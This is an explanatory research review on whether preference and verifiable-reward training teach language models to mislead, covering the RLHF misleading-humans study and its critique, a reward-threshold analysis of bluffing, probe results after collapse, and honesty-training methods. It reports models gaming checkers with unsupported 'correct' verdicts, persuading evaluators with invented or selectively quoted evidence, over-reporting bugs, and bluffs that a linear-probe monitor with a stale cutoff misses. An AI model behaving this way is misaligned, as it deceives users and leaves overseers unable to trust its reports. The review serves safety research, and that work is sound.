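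The difference carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, the assistant trained with later ratings did better than the one trained with immediate ratings, and across three benchmarks, immediate ratings left the model worse than it had been before training. Both assistants learned from preferences in the same shop, so the problem was asking for approval before the rater knew the result, not preference training itself.

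### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

The most cited evidence with human evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

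For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on human arguments, then applied reinforcement learning with one of two reward models, one trained on judgements of arguments about stories and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

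| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, so Wen and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made them more convincing without making them more correct. After training, the models that answered reading-comprehension questions invented evidence or quoted it selectively. The models that wrote programs produced code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. The researchers described these changes as an unintended result of common RLHF practice.

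*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) challenges that description. Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment, intending to build on it, and noticed that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code had cut each story to roughly its first 480 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as lacking enough information to identify the right answer.

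The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. Because neither model could identify the correct answer in most cases, training could improve little except persuasiveness.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can process longer texts, changed the reward model's prompt, and had the model reason before it answered. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But even with shortened stories, the new setup didn't reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the missing text can't fully explain that pattern.

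In a written reply, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long text either, and that a reward model that doesn't see the text simulates that weakness. They hadn't prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people, so they still considered the deception unintended. They also wrote that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, although the largest laboratories may be able to avoid it.

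A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural and had contrasted it with rewards designed to be exploited. The objection seems fair, because simulating a weak evaluator is realistic but is different from hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer.

The critique leaves much of the original study untested. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the work with human evaluators, so they haven't shown how people would judge the corrected model's arguments. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment. In that experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this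 explained most of the effect. They accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but question how often standard RLHF produces that result.

If a model hasn't seen the part of the story that answers a question, its activations are unlikely to represent the right answer, so a confident argument for the wrong one is closer to guessing than to lying. Wen and colleagues reported that a probing method that detected deliberately trained deception almost perfectly did no better than chance on their models. For questions the model couldn't answer, there may have been no hidden knowledge to detect.

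### Truthfulness scores before and after preference training

Older tests on ordinary preference data also found losses in truthfulness. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on preferences for helpful and harmless replies. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, then continued with either reinforcement learning or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions fell by an average of 25% (apparently a relative change). Most of the fall came from the supervised fine-tuning, so the result is rather weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

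The preferred replies came from a language model, and the people who chose them weren't mainly judging whether they were true. After training, the models agreed with stereotypes more than 80% of the time, up from less than 40%. Li and colleagues suggest that the preference data made the models more inclined to agree with users.

InstructGPT and the chat version of Llama 2 had improved on the same benchmark, so post-training can move truthfulness scores in either direction. The result probably depends on which replies a model learns to imitate and whether the people comparing replies can recognise false ones. A single score for the effect of RLHF would mix these causes.

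### When bluffing earns more than trying

In a November 2026 paper, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how large a reward for an unsupported answer has to be before a model trained with RLVR stops being honest, which none of the experiments above did. They studied tasks in which a program can check one answer but not its opposite.

For example, a function meant to return the nth term of an arithmetic progression might multiply the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. A model can call the function buggy and give an input that exposes the error. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, the function returns 7 instead of 9, which confirms the bug. No finite set of tests can confirm that a program is correct for every input, so developers who reward "correct" whenever their tests find no error will also reward it for buggy programs that pass. Bottman and Oblomkov call that answer a *bluff*, and an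 honest verdict with supporting evidence an *attempt*.

Let b be the reward for a bluff, r the reward for an attempt that the checker accepts, and p the share of attempts that it accepts. A bluff always earns b, while an attempt earns pr on average. GRPO compares each response with the average of its group. If k of n responses are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the expected scores are

bluff: [(n − k) / n] · (b − pr)

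attempt: (k / n) · (pr − b)

These formulas omit GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov left out of their training. Whenever a group contains both kinds of response, training favours whichever earns more on average. Honesty should therefore survive if

pr / b > 1

Suppose b is 0.6 and p is 0.77. If r is 0.62, an attempt earns about 0.48 on average. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the average reward is about 0.54, so each bluff scores about 0.06 above the group average and the attempts score about 0.06 below it on average. Training therefore makes bluffing more common, even though more than three-quarters of the attempts would succeed. If r is 0.97, an attempt earns about 0.75 on average. The bluffs then score about 0.07 below the group average and the attempts about 0.07 above it, so training favours the honest attempts.

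Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments used logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. The model should give a proof if it says the goal follows, but if it says the goal doesn't follow, it must list everything that does, and a program checks the list. The researchers deliberately gave a reward of 0.6 when the model said the goal followed but gave no valid proof, so that this answer had the same role as "correct" in the programming task.

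The starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on similar puzzles. It gave the honest verdict on about 99% of the puzzles whose goal didn't follow. The table shows that percentage after reinforcement learning with the checker.

| pr/b at the start | Runs | Honest verdicts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.93 | 2 | 35% and 76% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 68% to 85% |
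| 1.07 | 2 | 94% and 96% |
| 1.25 | 2 | 96% and 98% |
| 3.00 | 1 | 100% |

The formula predicts the main change well, but attempts survived in some runs where the ratio started just below 1, because p, their success rate, can rise during training. In the runs that started at 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1. The outcome depends on whether attempts become successful enough before bluffs replace them.

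A control experiment supports this explanation. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at the same initial rate, whether or not the supporting list was valid, so the model had no incentive to improve its attempts. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, meaning at most 20% of the final verdicts were honest. Of the nine matching runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between.

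Honesty can also fall at first when the ratio is slightly above 1. On puzzles whose goal does follow, training rightly reinforces that answer, and the change carries over to puzzles where it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the condition as κ:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on puzzles where the model still gives both verdicts. As the model settles on the right answer to the other puzzles, they contribute less to training and κ shrinks. In the runs at 1.07 and 1.25, honest verdicts fell to between 84% and 94% before recovering.

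The carry-over works in the other direction if the reward for the honest verdict is too large. In the programming task, two models called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct before reinforcement learning, but only 45% and 52% after training with pr/b set to 3. The large reward for finding bugs had taught them to report bugs that weren't there.

Rewards for admitting ignorance can fail in a similar way. In another experiment, a right answer to a mathematics problem scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. A model that is right with probability p should answer if p is greater than λ(1 − p). At its accuracy of about 70%, the starting model should answer if λ is below 2.34. Models trained with four times that penalty said they didn't know on at least 99% of test problems, including every one that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. "I don't know" is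 therefore a poor sign of honesty unless someone also checks what the model can do.

The comparison of rewards helps to explain the shop assistants' false claims, although RLHF has no exact checker. An assistant that admitted the cheapest television lacked the right screen disappointed the customer immediately. A false claim didn't lower its rating at that point, because the rater didn't yet know the outcome. When raters gave their ratings after the outcome, the false claim earned less reward.

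### What the probe showed after the collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the models that bluffed still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. The probe was 99% accurate on new puzzles. They then applied it to the trained models without changing its direction or cutoff.

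In ten models that had collapsed on the main set of puzzles, the probe still distinguished well between puzzles whose goal followed and puzzles whose goal didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with the original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose goal didn't follow. Its classifications had moved in the same direction as the models' answers.

Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the probe classifies any score above zero as "follows". Before training, the average score is −13 for puzzles whose goal doesn't follow and +25 for the others. After training, the averages are +8 and +25. Most scores are now above zero, so the original cutoff no longer separates the two groups, but puzzles whose goal follows still tend to score higher.

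The measured scores were similar to these numbers. In the collapsed models, the average score was between +2 and +13 for goals that didn't follow and between +22 and +27 for goals that did. In the models that stayed honest, the average for goals that didn't follow was between −18 and −9. New probes fitted to the collapsed models were 97.5% to 98.8% accurate, so the activations had kept nearly all the information that a linear probe could use.

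The reward is a likely reason the distinction survived. Training had to make the model say that the goal followed, but it didn't have to make the two kinds of puzzle look identical inside the model. Once every response in a group was an unproved bluff, they all earned the same reward, so comparing them no longer changed the model. On puzzles whose goal did follow, a valid proof still earned 1 instead of 0.6, so information about what followed from the facts still helped the model earn more reward.

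It is less clear what the probe was detecting. Before training, the model's verdict was nearly always right, so a direction that predicted the verdict would have looked the same as one that represented the truth. If the probe was tracking the verdict, that could explain why its scores shifted when the verdicts did. A collapsed model gives the same verdict on almost every puzzle, so the verdict can't explain the remaining separation. But the model might still favour that verdict more strongly when it is true, and the probe could be detecting that difference. The researchers didn't change the activations in this test, so it shows that the model represents the distinction but doesn't show how the model uses it.

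For monitoring, the shift matters as much as the high AUROC, because a monitor with the old cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs. A few labelled examples from the trained model could reveal the problem and help set a new cutoff, but only for questions whose answers people can label reliably.

On harder puzzles, where the original probe was only about 90% accurate, its AUROC in six collapsed models was 0.90 to 0.95. All the probe results come from one 3-billion-parameter model and one type of puzzle, with a reward that deliberately favoured bluffing. They show that reinforcement learning can change what a model reports without removing the underlying distinction, but not that RLHF usually does this or that the same would happen with a disputed fact. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite work on models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, in which probes for that kind of cheating still worked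 after RLVR but probes for deception in general did much worse.

### Training a model to report what it represents

There is little direct evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a model's statements match its internal signals more closely. Training designed for honesty, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, has produced more promising results.

One approach changes what earns a reward. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a study in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to training, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored that willingness. Another study they cite combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the result. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 80%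 and 0.20 for stating 100%, so the model does better by stating the true probability.

Another approach separates the honest report from the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer. OpenAI rewarded honest confessions regardless of how well the model had done the task, so admitting a shortcut didn't reduce its reward for the task. The models seldom failed to confess misbehaviour. The paper's own method puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore can't affect that answer, whereas confession training changes the weights the model uses for everything.

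*Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that a model's own view matters in this kind of training. The researchers fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes in their earlier replies. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives, which the training hadn't covered. To find out why, the researchers chose difficult questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief.

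They then built two sets of training examples. In one, the model learned to call the correct answer true and its own answer false, which matched the facts but contradicted its apparent belief, and most of the wider improvement in honesty disappeared. In the other, the model learned to call its own wrong answer true and the correct answer false, and much of the improvement returned even though these statements were false.

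This suggests that the model was learning to report its own view, and that correct labels can teach it something else when they contradict that view. Developers who want a model to be honest may therefore need to know what it believes as well as what is true. However, the experiment inferred the model's beliefs from its repeated answers and didn't check them with a probe.

Accurate self-reports can also appear without training on reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to make choices on behalf of 100 characters with randomly generated preferences, but never trained them to describe those preferences. During training, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the choices rose modestly to 0.92, while its score for describing the preferences faithfully rose sharply to 0.83. Smaller models didn't show this effect for the random preferences.

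The researchers compared an early version of the 32-billion-parameter model with a later, more faithful one by disabling parts of each. The later version was sensitive to this disabling five to six layers earlier than the early version was. They suggest that faithful reports depend on information about preferences reaching the right place in the network. If so, a model could represent something for a while before it could report it, and further training could connect the representation to the report. The experiment used invented preferences and fine-tuning on choices, so whether RLHF does the same for facts is an open question.
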